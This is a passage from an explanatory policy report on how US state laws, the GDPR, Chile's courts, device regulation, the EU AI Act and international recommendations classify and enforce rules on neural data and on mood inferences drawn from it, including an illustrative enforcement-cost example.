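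Unlike the neural data definitions, Delaware's statute also treats an inference drawn from other data as sensitive when a company uses it to reveal a sensitive category, such as a medical diagnosis. The mood software would come under this rule if it indicated depression, but probably not if it reported only that someone looked bored. Colorado's privacy rules also require consent for some sensitive inferences. These provisions depend on what the company has concluded, whether from a brain signal or a camera.

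Legislators have not yet settled how to classify neural data. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* describes bills that class them as biometric data, as another type of sensitive consumer data, or as a category of their own. Vermont's separate declaration of neurological rights, the General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), directs an advisory council to propose definitions by January 2027.

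At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that handle neural data unfairly or deceptively. Antonopoulos points out in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to apply those tests case by case. The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study how companies collect and use neural data and to report on the gaps in existing law. It would not add any duties for companies. The bill covers signals from the central and peripheral nervous systems, and "other related data", such as eye movements and heart rate, from which software can infer mental states. The FTC would therefore have to study the mood software that most of the state definitions exclude.

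### Brain data under the GDPR and Chile's constitution

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. It has no category for neural data, but it covers readings from all three products as long as someone can link them to a user. EMOTIV files recordings under a random number, but while an account still connects that number to a name, the GDPR would call this pseudonymisation and treat the recordings as personal data in the hands of a company that can reverse it. Once the account is gone, the recordings remain personal data only if someone could still identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

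Stricter rules apply to the "special categories" in Article 9, which include health data, as well as biometric data when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. To process data in these categories, the company needs explicit consent or another ground listed in the article. An EEG recording can qualify as health data, because the regulation's preamble extends that term to information about a person's physiological state, whatever its source. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can also belong to a special category when it reveals the sensitive information only indirectly. The case concerned declarations by Lithuanian public officials, in which the name of a partner could reveal someone's sexual orientation.

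By the same reasoning, the mood software would be processing health data if its output revealed depression, and so would the wristband if it revealed a tremor. A score showing that someone lost concentration one afternoon probably reveals nothing about their health. It is still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis and a defined purpose, but the extra protection of Article 9 may not apply. The European categories are therefore weakest for ordinary mental states, which many supporters of neural data laws worry about.

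Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment is in the part of the constitution that protects life and physical and mental integrity, not the part on privacy. It protects information drawn from brain activity, which covers a focus score more clearly than some American definitions do. It probably doesn't cover the mood software, because that software takes nothing directly from the brain. The amendment calls for further legislation, but the Supreme Court applied it in *Girardi v. Emotiv* without waiting for any.

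The table below shows which products' data each American state law protects as neural data, and which the GDPR protects as personal data. The entries apply only to companies large enough for the law to bind them. A product marked "no" may still come under a state's general privacy or health data rules.

| Law | EEG headband | Muscle-signal wristband | Mood from eye movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Probably | No |
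| Colorado | Yes, unless the identification condition applies | Probably, with the same doubt | No |
| Connecticut | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Montana | Yes, if the maker counts as an "entity" | Doubtful, even if the maker counts | No |
| Vermont, from 2028 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Delaware, from 2027 | Yes | Unclear | Only if the result reveals a sensitive category |
| GDPR | Yes, often as health data | Yes, usually as ordinary personal data | Yes, as health data if it reveals a condition |
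| Chile's constitution | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |

### The purpose of the device

Medical-device law, by contrast, depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention from labels, advertisements and other evidence. A headband advertised for seizure detection is therefore a medical device, but one with identical electrodes advertised for relaxation may not be subject to device rules.

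The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk. EEG recorders are generally in class II, and a maker usually gets clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. High-risk implants are in class III and normally need the agency's approval based on clinical evidence. The FDA examines whether the device is safe and effective and, for connected devices, whether it is secure against hackers. Neither process deals much with what a company later does with recordings, and the FDA doesn't decide whether the company may use them to train an AI model.

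The wellness exemption has two parts. In 2016 Congress changed the legal definition of a device to exclude software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA has also stated in guidance that it does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products marketed only for general wellness, such as relaxation, sleep or concentration. This guidance is not binding, so much of the consumer market depends on a policy that the agency could change without a vote in Congress.

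The exemption covers most headbands that only record, but not every product sold for self-improvement. The FDA's guidance gives a neurostimulator marketed to improve memory as an example of a product that is not low-risk, because electrical stimulation can injure the user. The wristband and the mood software would normally fall outside device law too, unless their makers claimed the products could diagnose a disorder.

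A wellness headband thus lacks two sets of protections. Nobody has to check before sale whether its focus score measures focus, and HIPAA generally doesn't apply to recordings that a consumer company collects directly from its customers. Colorado's legislators gave this as a reason for their statute, finding that non-invasive devices outside medical settings generally "operate without regulation or data protection standards".

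The EU closes part of this gap for stimulators. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies to certain products with no medical purpose, including equipment that sends currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change the activity of brain cells. In 2022 the European Commission put these non-invasive stimulators in class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. A company that sells a stimulation headset to video gamers must therefore have an independent body assess it before sale. The company has to show that the headset performs as claimed and that its risks are acceptable, but not that it benefits anyone's health.

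The rule is about physical injury, so it leaves out headbands that only record. Those without a medical purpose come under general product safety law and the GDPR instead. The rule may also leave out a stimulator that clips to the ear and acts on a nerve there, because the current doesn't have to pass through the skull.

China also classifies devices by medical purpose and risk. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 doesn't mention neural data, but its definition of sensitive information includes personal information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The law lists medical and biometric information as examples. A company needs a specific purpose, a sufficient need and the person's separate consent to process such information. Brain recordings fit this definition, which doesn't depend on whether data come from the central or peripheral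 nervous system, but officials have more room to decide what counts as sensitive. China's 2024 ethics guidelines for research on brain-computer interfaces are more specific, but they are not a statute.

### The use of AI

The EU's AI Act directly regulates some of the conclusions AI systems draw about people. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Because the ban depends on what the software does and where it is used, it applies to cameras as well as headbands. It applies even if the company is small or the employee consents.

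Whether the ban covers EEG depends on whether EEG counts as biometric data under the Act. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply the same limit to the ban, so it doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of her emails. The Act's definition of biometric data includes data from the technical processing of a person's physiological characteristics. Unlike the GDPR's definition, it doesn't require that the data allow anyone to identify the person, so the identification condition that may undermine Colorado's statute isn't an obstacle here. EEG appears to meet the Act's definition, as do muscle signals and eye movements.

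The definition of an emotion is less clear. The Act's preamble lists states such as happiness, anger and shame, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. An employer could therefore use a headband to detect that a pilot is falling asleep. If an EU employer copied the Chinese sensor hats, the ban would cover monitoring workers' emotions but not their fatigue, even if one sensor measured both.

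Under the Commission's guidelines, a school breaks the ban if it uses emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. An examiner may use eye tracking to see where a candidate is looking, but not to detect anxiety. A focus score lies between these cases. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could interpret the ban differently.

The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. A medical use means something like treatment, and general monitoring of employees' stress or burnout doesn't qualify. The ban is also narrow. It doesn't apply to a shop that studies its customers' reactions, a call centre that analyses callers' voices, or someone who buys a meditation headband for use at home. But the call centre may not infer the emotions of its own staff.

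Since August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition in the ways the Act permits have had to inform the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these permitted uses as high-risk, which will require developers to manage risks, document their systems and provide for human oversight. Legislators have postponed these high-risk duties, among others, to December 2027. Until then, a company in the EU can sell mood-reading software to shops without meeting them, although the GDPR still applies.

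Two other parts of the Act are relevant to neurotechnology. One bans AI that uses subliminal or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and the preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means. The other regulates general-purpose AI models, for which there is also a voluntary code of practice. The Commission's test for such models is mainly whether they can generate language, images or video. A brain foundation model that only analyses EEG would probably not qualify, even if developers adapted it to dozens of tasks.

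California enacted a similar workplace rule on 30 September. The text, available in *AB 1883* (2026), the news organisation CalMatters' record of the bill, forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. The rule applies from January 2027, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The mood software falls under the ban on recognising emotions, although it produces no neural data by California's definition. The ban on collecting neural data covers an AI headband whatever it measures, and probably the wristband too, even if an employee uses it only to move a cursor.

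Fatigue monitoring could test the statute's wording. The statute doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise" if the tool does neither of the forbidden things. Barnes & Thornburg take this to mean that safety tools are lawful only if they avoid both. An employer might argue that the words exempt every safety use, including a cap that warns a lorry driver who is nodding off. A clearer exemption covers aviation, space and defence work where a federal rule or contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. Before passing the bill, legislators dropped restrictions on employers using surveillance tools to infer a worker's religious beliefs, disability status or ancestral history.

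### Source-based and use-based rules

A manager could use a headband or a camera to learn that an employee is anxious, and the employee would have the same reason to object to either. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, and the neuroethics researcher José Muñoz hold that law should govern harmful inferences and uses, whatever the source of the data. The Neurorights Foundation holds that neural data should have the strongest available protection from the moment it is collected.

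Solove's *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) challenges all legal categories of sensitive data, not only neural data. Software can infer sensitive facts from almost any personal information, so legislators who try to list the sensitive kinds must either include nearly everything or leave out data that can cause the same harm. Solove proposes basing the law on the harm and risk that each use of data creates.

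Neural data laws can define their subject too broadly or too narrowly. Victory observes that typing on a keyboard involves signals from the brain through the peripheral nerves to the hands, so a broad definition could in theory make every keystroke sensitive data. A narrow definition leaves out heart rate, breathing, sweat and speech, from which software can also infer emotion, possibly better than from a brain signal. It also gives companies that want to know how people feel a reason to switch from EEG to cameras if consent for EEG becomes burdensome. Singling out the brain may also encourage people to overestimate how well the devices can read minds, when they give only clues to what someone might be thinking or feeling.

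The best reply is that rules about uses often apply too late. Colorado's legislators found that people who wear a brain device cannot choose which neural information to disclose, and are unlikely to understand what others could decode from it in future. Stanford's sleep patients were in this position in 1999. A law against harmful inferences would apply only once somebody drew one, and the company might already have shared the recording by then. Some harms require no inference by the company, since an archive that nobody analyses can still leak. Only a rule about storing the data would have required the company to protect or delete it.

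Source-based rules are also easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a company holds EEG files and has consent forms for them. To enforce a ban on inferring anxiety, she has to know what the software computes and what its scores mean. She can't rely on the company's labels for this, because it can call the same output "engagement" in one market and "stress" in another.

There is also a political argument for limiting statutes to neural data, which is that a narrow bill is more likely to pass and a failed bill protects no one. In her briefing note for the Foundation, Collins advises legislators to protect neural data alone and exclude data "inferred from nonneural information gathered by biosensors". She reports that the first four states all considered and rejected the broader approach, whereas neural data bills passed California's chambers by 38 votes to 0 and 76 to 0, and Montana's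 by 99 to 0 and 49 to 1. The American Medical Association's policy-making body adopted a similar definition in June 2025 and opposed widening it.

But that is an argument about what legislatures will accept. Collins also claims that nonneural sensor data are "much less sensitive", which is the weaker part of the Foundation's case. SleepFM's predictions didn't come from brain signals alone, so its results don't support a sharp distinction between neural and nonneural data. The definition Collins recommends also doesn't expressly mention conclusions drawn from neural data. The Foundation's reasoning would have to extend to them, because a company that deletes the recording but keeps a note that the customer is probably depressed still has the information that could hurt her.

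Use-based rules are also hard to define. An inference of anxiety can help a therapist but harm an employee, so legislators have to specify who may not make it and where. The AI Act names workplaces and schools, and its rule is clear partly because it leaves out shops, insurers and landlords. A broader ban on "harmful" inferences would cover those settings too, but companies would have to guess what a court might consider harmful.

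The two kinds of rule work best at different stages, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. It is practical to base rules for storage, security and resale on the data's source, since nobody yet knows what the recording will reveal. For decisions about a job or a loan, it matters little which sensor produced the score. California and Delaware were able to combine both approaches without deciding whether brain data are unique. California's workplace statute is already in place, and Delaware's will give neural data extra protection from collection while also covering some inferences from other sources.

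## How binding rules are enforced and what they cost

A company covered by a statute on brain data may still decide to break it. Economists usually analyse that decision with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968 in *Crime and Punishment*. In this model, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule when

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that someone catches and penalises the company for breaking the rule, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the company gains by breaking it.

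### A worked example

Suppose a headband maker has 40,000 customers in one state and could earn $400,000 by selling their recordings without consent. Cooley's survey of bills from early 2026 gives realistic penalties. Alabama's bill relied on the attorney general, who could seek up to $3,000 per violation. An Illinois bill, SB 2994, let individuals sue for at least $2,500 if the company was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Even at $2,500 each, claims from all 40,000 customers would total $100 million. The table assumes one violation per customer and a class action that settles for a tenth of that total. Its probabilities and settlements are invented.

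| Who enforces | Chance of a penalty | Penalty | Expected penalty | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, who settles | 2% | $2 million | $40,000 | 20% |
| Attorney general, who wins the maximum | 2% | $120 million | $2.4 million | 0.33% |
| Customers, who settle a class action | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | 4% |

The company sells the recordings in the first case and obeys the law in the other two. The attorney general's settlement differs from the class action because of who looks for violations and how hard they press. An attorney general's office has a limited budget and many other laws to enforce, while a class-action lawyer earns a share of whatever the customers win. The amounts in the statutes don't explain the difference, since Alabama's maximum is higher than the lower Illinois sum.

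The formula leaves out several things that can reverse these results. One is that a company can't pay more than it has. If the headband maker's assets are worth $3 million, the class action's expected cost falls from $1 million to $300,000, and selling the recordings becomes profitable again. Raising the statutory damages would make no difference to such a company.

The formula also assumes that a company that obeys the law won't be penalized. If the law is vague, that assumption can fail, and even heavy penalties can deter badly. Suppose the definition of neural data is so vague that an obedient company still has a 7% chance of paying the same $10 million. Obeying then lowers its risk only from 10% to 7%, which is worth $300,000, less than the $400,000 it gives up.

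Legal fees, lost customers and court orders to change a product add to the cost of breaking the law, while long delays reduce it. Some managers also obey a law simply because it is the law.

### *Girardi v. Emotiv*

The best-known case about consumer brain data involved no fine. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator who had helped initiate the 2021 constitutional amendment, bought an Insight headset from EMOTIV's website and received it in March 2022. According to Context's *Hands off my brainwaves*, he bought it to test the amendment.

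According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), Girardi had to open an account on EMOTIV's cloud service and accept its terms to record his brain activity, then accept them again when he linked the headset to the software. He chose the free licence, which did not let him export his recordings. EMOTIV stored them on its servers, and its policy allowed it to keep brain data for research after a customer closed the account. Girardi argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification, resale and uses he had not agreed to. He asked the courts to make EMOTIV delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so.

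EMOTIV replied that Girardi had expressly consented and had never asked it to delete anything, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical and common to any online service. It also argued that its research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's data protection law did not cover.

A lower court ruled against Girardi in May 2023, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision on 9 August. It rejected the anonymity argument by citing a statute on scientific research that requires study participants to give specific, informed consent. The court held that a customer does not give that consent by accepting a device's terms of service, even if the company later anonymises the recordings. It also drew a broader principle from the constitutional amendment and international texts, including UNESCO declarations, that the authorities should examine technology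 of this kind before anyone sells it. It found violations of Girardi's rights to physical and psychological integrity and to privacy, but not of the two other constitutional rights he had invoked.

The court ordered EMOTIV to delete Girardi's data and told the public health institute and the customs service to evaluate the headset. It imposed no fine and awarded no damages. Context reports that the court declined his request to make EMOTIV change its privacy policy.

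Lawyers disagree about how much the amendment contributed. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino argue in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that the court could have interpreted existing data protection law to treat neural data as sensitive, though they favour new rights that go beyond data protection. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the result. This is plausible because the court also relied on the research statute. The case therefore doesn't prove that brain data need their own constitutional right, although the amendment prompted Girardi to sue.

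Although the order carried no fine, EMOTIV told Context that it would delete Girardi's account and data, and that it had halted sales in Chile until it could show that it complied with Chilean law.

The review that the court wanted had less effect. The health institute had already told the judges that the Insight headset needed no authorisation. In 2024 it concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because EMOTIV did not market it for diagnosis or treatment, and was therefore outside the institute's ordinary jurisdiction. Stanford Law School observes that this left no regulator clearly responsible for what such a product infers about its users. A bill with detailed rules on brain data had passed Chile's Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026. A general data protection law, due to take effect in December 2026, creates an agency that can fine companies.

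Outside Chile, EMOTIV's practice appears much the same, since its 2025 privacy policy still lets it keep recordings from deleted accounts.

### Enforcement in the United States

No authority appears to have brought a public case under any American state's neural data provisions. Colorado's, the oldest, have been in force for little more than two years, and the state attorney general can seek penalties for violations, as JD Supra's *Neurotechnologies and neural data* explains. It is too early to conclude that the states won't enforce these laws, especially since the older ones exempt many small companies. California enforces the privacy act to which it added neural data. In 2025 its attorney general obtained $1.55 million from the website Healthline, partly for sharing article titles that suggested a reader had a particular illness.

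The FTC could act without a neural data statute. Antonopoulos thinks its Health Breach Notification Rule probably applies to neural data. The FTC has interpreted the rule to cover companies that share health data without permission, and in 2023 used it to obtain $1.5 million from GoodRx, a prescription discount service. Under the rule, the FTC can seek a fine for a first offence, which it usually can't do when a company has only acted unfairly or deceptively.

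Companies may also have little contact with data protection authorities. In October 2026 the OECD published a paper on neural data governance that included a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, quotes Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, as saying that the firms reported dealing with medical-device regulators but "almost none" reported contact with data protection authorities. This is Genser's description of the results, and 16 firms can't represent the whole industry.

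One would still expect the pattern he describes, because device regulators review implants before sale, while data protection law generally requires no licence. A data protection authority may therefore hear of a company only after a complaint or a leak. The lack of contact suggests that few of the firms had a regulator examining what they did with recordings, though it doesn't show that they broke any privacy law.

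### Fines under the GDPR

The GDPR has a longer enforcement record. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey* (2025) counted about €5.9 billion in fines by January 2025. Ireland's authority had imposed €3.5 billion of that, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland and the GDPR usually gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters. In May 2025 the Irish authority fined TikTok another €530 million, mainly for unlawfully transferring European users' data to China.

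The privacy group noyb (2025), which campaigns for stricter enforcement, calculated in *Data Protection Day* that only 1.3% of cases before the national authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. Many complaints are minor or mistaken, so the figure doesn't measure how often serious violations go unpunished. But a small headband maker has less reason to fear a fine than the total of €5.9 billion suggests.

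Cases against large companies can take years. noyb complained about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. The Irish authority first proposed fines of €28 million to €36 million in the Facebook case. Other countries' authorities objected, and in January 2023 the Irish authority announced fines totalling €390 million for the two services. Appeals then delay payment, because Irish law doesn't let the authority collect a fine while an appeal is pending. By early 2026 it had collected only about €20 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed. An EU regulation adopted in 2025 will set deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations from 2027.

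Enforcement is harder still against a company with no office or assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs it found online. The Dutch, French, Greek and Italian authorities fined it a total of about €90 million. Clearview denied that the GDPR applied to it and had apparently paid none of the fines when noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025. A company that sells headbands to Europeans has more to lose, because it needs European shops, payment services and customers.

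### Private lawsuits in Illinois and public ones in Texas

Illinois and Texas have similar laws on biometric data but enforce them differently. Both require companies to get consent before collecting identifiers such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry. Neither law lists brain signals, so a headband that records only EEG is probably not covered, but camera software that maps a user's face to infer mood may be.

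The Illinois act of 2008 lets individuals claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Lawsuits multiplied after the state's supreme court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people could sue without showing any actual injury. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that recognised faces in users' photographs. It then shut the system down in 2021 and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern and uncertainty about regulation, so the lawsuit was probably not the only cause.

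In Texas, only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation. The current statute dates from 2009, but the attorney general did not sue under it until 2022, after Facebook had already settled with private plaintiffs in Illinois. Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion, so a public enforcer can win more than private plaintiffs.

Even so, the Texas law may have changed some conduct before anyone enforced it. According to a 2021 FTC complaint, the photo storage company Everalbum let users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union choose whether to turn on facial recognition. Until April 2019, everyone else had it on automatically and couldn't turn it off. Texas and Washington left enforcement to their attorneys general, neither of whom had yet brought a case under their state's biometric law. Everalbum may have found it easier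 to treat all four places alike. Still, it initially offered the choice only where a statute required one, which is unusually direct evidence that binding rules can have an effect.

Private lawsuits can also produce penalties out of proportion to the harm. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, but that judges could award less than the full amount. White Castle estimated that 9,500 employees could claim more than $17 billion. A single $1,000 award per employee would have totaled $9.5 million. In August 2024 the legislature amended the act so that a person scanned repeatedly by the same method can recover damages only once.

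The same question would arise for a headband that uploads a recording every night. A legislature that gives customers a private right of action can avoid the problem by stating from the start whether damages accrue per person or per recording.

### Orders to delete models

A fine alone lets a company keep whatever it built from the data, so the FTC has also ordered some companies to delete their models. Everalbum had told users that it would delete their photographs if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them indefinitely. It also used users' photographs to develop facial recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. The FTC's 2021 order imposed no fine but required Everalbum to delete the retained photographs and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and to destroy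 algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

Deletion alone is a weak deterrent if it takes away only what the company gained, because a company with a 2% chance of being caught would expect to keep its gain 98% of the time. For a brain foundation model, though, the loss could be much larger than the gain. Suppose a developer trained a model on 40,000 hours of EEG, including 1,000 hours it obtained unlawfully. Developers can't easily remove the effect of those hours from a finished model, so if the developer had to delete the model, it would also lose the benefit of the 39,000 lawful hours until it trained a new one. That risk would give the developer a strong reason to check where every recording came from.

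The FTC has not publicly ordered anyone to delete a model trained on brain data. Its orders to delete other models have come mostly from settlements, so courts have rarely had to decide how far this power extends. Such an order is also less useful once a developer has published a model, because it doesn't remove the copies that other people have downloaded.

### What compliance costs

The GDPR also provides the best evidence of what strict data rules cost. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. The researchers consider the missing new apps the greater loss, because developers can't know in advance which apps will succeed. They estimate that the GDPR will eventually reduce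 the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

That estimate leaves out the value of the privacy people gained. It also has no comparison group, because the store sells the same apps worldwide. Google was removing low-quality apps during the same period, so the fall may overstate the GDPR's effect.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) makes a better comparison, using a cloud provider's records to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they otherwise would have. The paper calculates that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Some of this reduction was intended, because the law bars companies from keeping data they don't need. Developers of brain models may lose more than most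 companies from storing less data, because they depend on large archives.

Young companies seem to have suffered more. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that investment in European technology ventures fell relative to investment in American ones. The fall was larger for new ventures and those whose business relied on data, a description that fits most makers of consumer headbands.

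Binding rules can also hinder research. Three associations of European academies, ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM (2021), reported in *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* that the GDPR's transfer rules had affected more than 5,000 projects with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2019. The rules generally require a foreign recipient to accept European safeguards by contract, but US federal agencies said that US law prevented them from signing the standard terms. The figure counts projects that met difficulties rather than projects that stopped. It covers all health research, but brain researchers depend heavily on pooled data because one hospital seldom has enough patients with a rare condition.

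The United States restricts data transfers too. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia and four other countries from its controlled-access data repositories, some of which hold brain scans. The rule is clear, and it hinders researchers in those countries because it denies them data, not because they are unsure what it allows.

### What uncertainty costs

Not knowing what a rule requires also creates costs. A company can estimate the price of a consent form and how many customers will refuse. But if it doesn't know whether a rule covers its product, it may pay for legal advice, delay a launch or give up a lawful use. Michelakaki, an OECD analyst quoted by LaCasse, says most of the 16 firms wanted more clarity about how to classify neural data and how medical-device, AI and privacy rules fit together.

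Researchers face the same problem when they share recordings between states. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) describes the states' differing definitions as a challenge for institutions that collect and share brain data. A university could apply the strictest definition everywhere, but it would then bear the cost of complying with it even in states that had chosen a narrower one.

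The studies of the GDPR don't separate the two kinds of cost. Jia, Jin and Wagman measured investment in the law's early period, when companies had few decisions to guide them, so some of the fall in investment may reflect uncertainty that later cleared. Some questions took much longer to settle. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed only in September 2025 that coded data can fall outside the definition of personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. That could make it easier to send EEG recordings to a foreign laboratory without the key that links them to patients.

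Regulators can reduce uncertainty without weakening protection. The UK's data protection authority plans to publish draft guidance on neural data for consultation in early 2027, while few consumers yet own the latest devices. Colorado could state whether its identification condition applies to neural data. If it said the condition doesn't apply, headband makers would have to obtain consent, but they would no longer have to pay lawyers to advise on whether they need it.

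## International recommendations and what states do with them

Laws classify neural data differently from place to place, which causes difficulties for device makers and for researchers who share recordings. International organisations have tried to supply common definitions and principles. The OECD and UNESCO have each adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology, a committee of the Council of Europe has drafted guidelines, and UN bodies have published several human rights reports. None of these texts binds companies, so the protection they give depends largely on how governments act on them.

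### What a recommendation requires of a state

The OECD's founding convention allows its Council to take decisions, which bind member countries, or to make recommendations, which do not. The OECD (2025) counted 270 legal instruments in force and described the vast majority as non-binding. A government that adheres to a recommendation makes a political promise to do its best to carry it out. Courts cannot enforce this promise, but other governments can ask in committee what that government has done to keep it.

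UNESCO's constitution is a treaty, and it places two binding procedural duties on member states even though the recommendations themselves are not binding. Each state must submit a recommendation to its competent authorities, such as its parliament or a ministry, within a year of the end of the conference that adopted it. The state must also report to UNESCO on what it did next. For the neurotechnology recommendation, the deadline for submission was November 2026.

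A government can meet both duties without changing anything, by sending the text to a ministry that takes no action and then reporting that to UNESCO. UNESCO usually collects such reports every four years, so the first on neurotechnology would be due around 2029. UNESCO can publish an embarrassing result, but it can't impose fines.

### What the OECD and UNESCO ask for

The OECD addressed its 2019 recommendation to adhering governments and to "all actors", meaning the organisations and individuals who develop or use neurotechnology. By April 2024, 39 countries had adhered, according to the OECD's *Neurotech toolkit*. The recommendation's stated purpose is responsible innovation "for health", which it defines as complete physical, mental and social well-being. This definition could extend the recommendation to headbands sold for concentration, since many of their makers claim to improve well-being.

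Its definition of data is narrower, since "personal brain data" must concern the brain of an identifiable person. A wristband's muscle signals therefore probably don't qualify, and EMOTIV could repeat its argument that a recording without a name identifies nobody. The principle on data protection partly makes up for this by also covering other information gained through neurotechnology.

UNESCO's 2025 recommendation has a wider scope. In a January 2026 brochure, three of UNESCO's national commissions explain that it covers neural data and other data from which someone can infer a mental state, such as eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance. It therefore covers software that reads mood through a camera, which most of the American definitions exclude. The recommendation addresses research organisations and companies as well as states, according to *UNESCO adopts first global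 framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

Some of UNESCO's requests are specific enough to put in a statute. For example, it asks states to rule out neurotechnology that aims to boost the performance of healthy children, and to ensure that glasses and earbuds with neural sensors have a simple way to opt out. The brochure uses words such as "shall" and "prohibits", but UNESCO can only advise states.

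| | OECD, 2019 | UNESCO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Mainly data about an identifiable person's brain | Neural data, and other data that can reveal mental states |
| Work | Protect people from discrimination based on brain data | Voluntary use, agreed with workers, with limits on collection and sharing |
| Reuse of recordings | Let people choose how others use and share their data | Require explicit opt-in or another legal basis |
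| Follow-up | A report within five years, then at least every ten | Reports from member states |

Suppose a haulage company wants its drivers to wear headbands that detect drowsiness. Under the OECD's principles, governments should promote policies against using the recordings to discriminate in employment, and should try to prevent "unconsented assessment". The principles don't give drivers a say in the scheme or limit monitoring to working hours. Under UNESCO's recommendation, the company would have to decide on the scheme jointly with its workers and monitor them only during working hours. Each driver could refuse or withdraw, and the company could not pass the recordings to an outsider without the driver's explicit approval and a legal basis.

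On this point UNESCO asks for more than the EU's AI Act, whose ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't cover fatigue. California's 2026 workplace statute is stricter still, because it generally forbids employers to collect neural data with AI surveillance tools. UNESCO's wording also leaves governments some hard decisions. For example, UNESCO asks them to stop employers from using the data for "illegitimate purposes", but legislators would have to define those purposes.

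Neither organisation gives developers a clear answer about training AI on old recordings. The OECD wants people to have options for deleting their data, but it also encourages shared archives for open science. It doesn't set a retention period or address whether a company may train a model on recordings it collected for another purpose. UNESCO asks for opt-in "or a legal basis", so a state could pass a law that permits reuse without consent. A hospital could then keep using its archive for research, but a company could do the same if the law were loose enough.

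### Guidelines that interpret a treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has a binding data protection treaty, Convention 108 of 1981. More than 50 states are party to the convention, and a 2018 protocol updates it for states that ratify the protocol. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) explain how the original and updated conventions apply to neural data. Such guidelines create no new duties, but a court or data protection authority could use them to decide what an existing duty, such as the duty to collect data only for a legitimate purpose, means for an EEG archive.

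The draft would forbid companies from inferring political beliefs, private memories or subconscious biases from neural data for commercial purposes, even with the person's consent. This probably does more than interpret the updated convention, which allows organisations to process data on the basis of consent or another legitimate ground in law. A company could therefore argue that the draft adds a prohibition to which the states never agreed.

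The draft would also set stricter limits on uses such as performance measurement and AI development than on medicine and research. Scientists could use neural data without explicit consent if they had safeguards such as anonymisation. Chile's Supreme Court was stricter in *Girardi v. Emotiv*, where it required specific consent.

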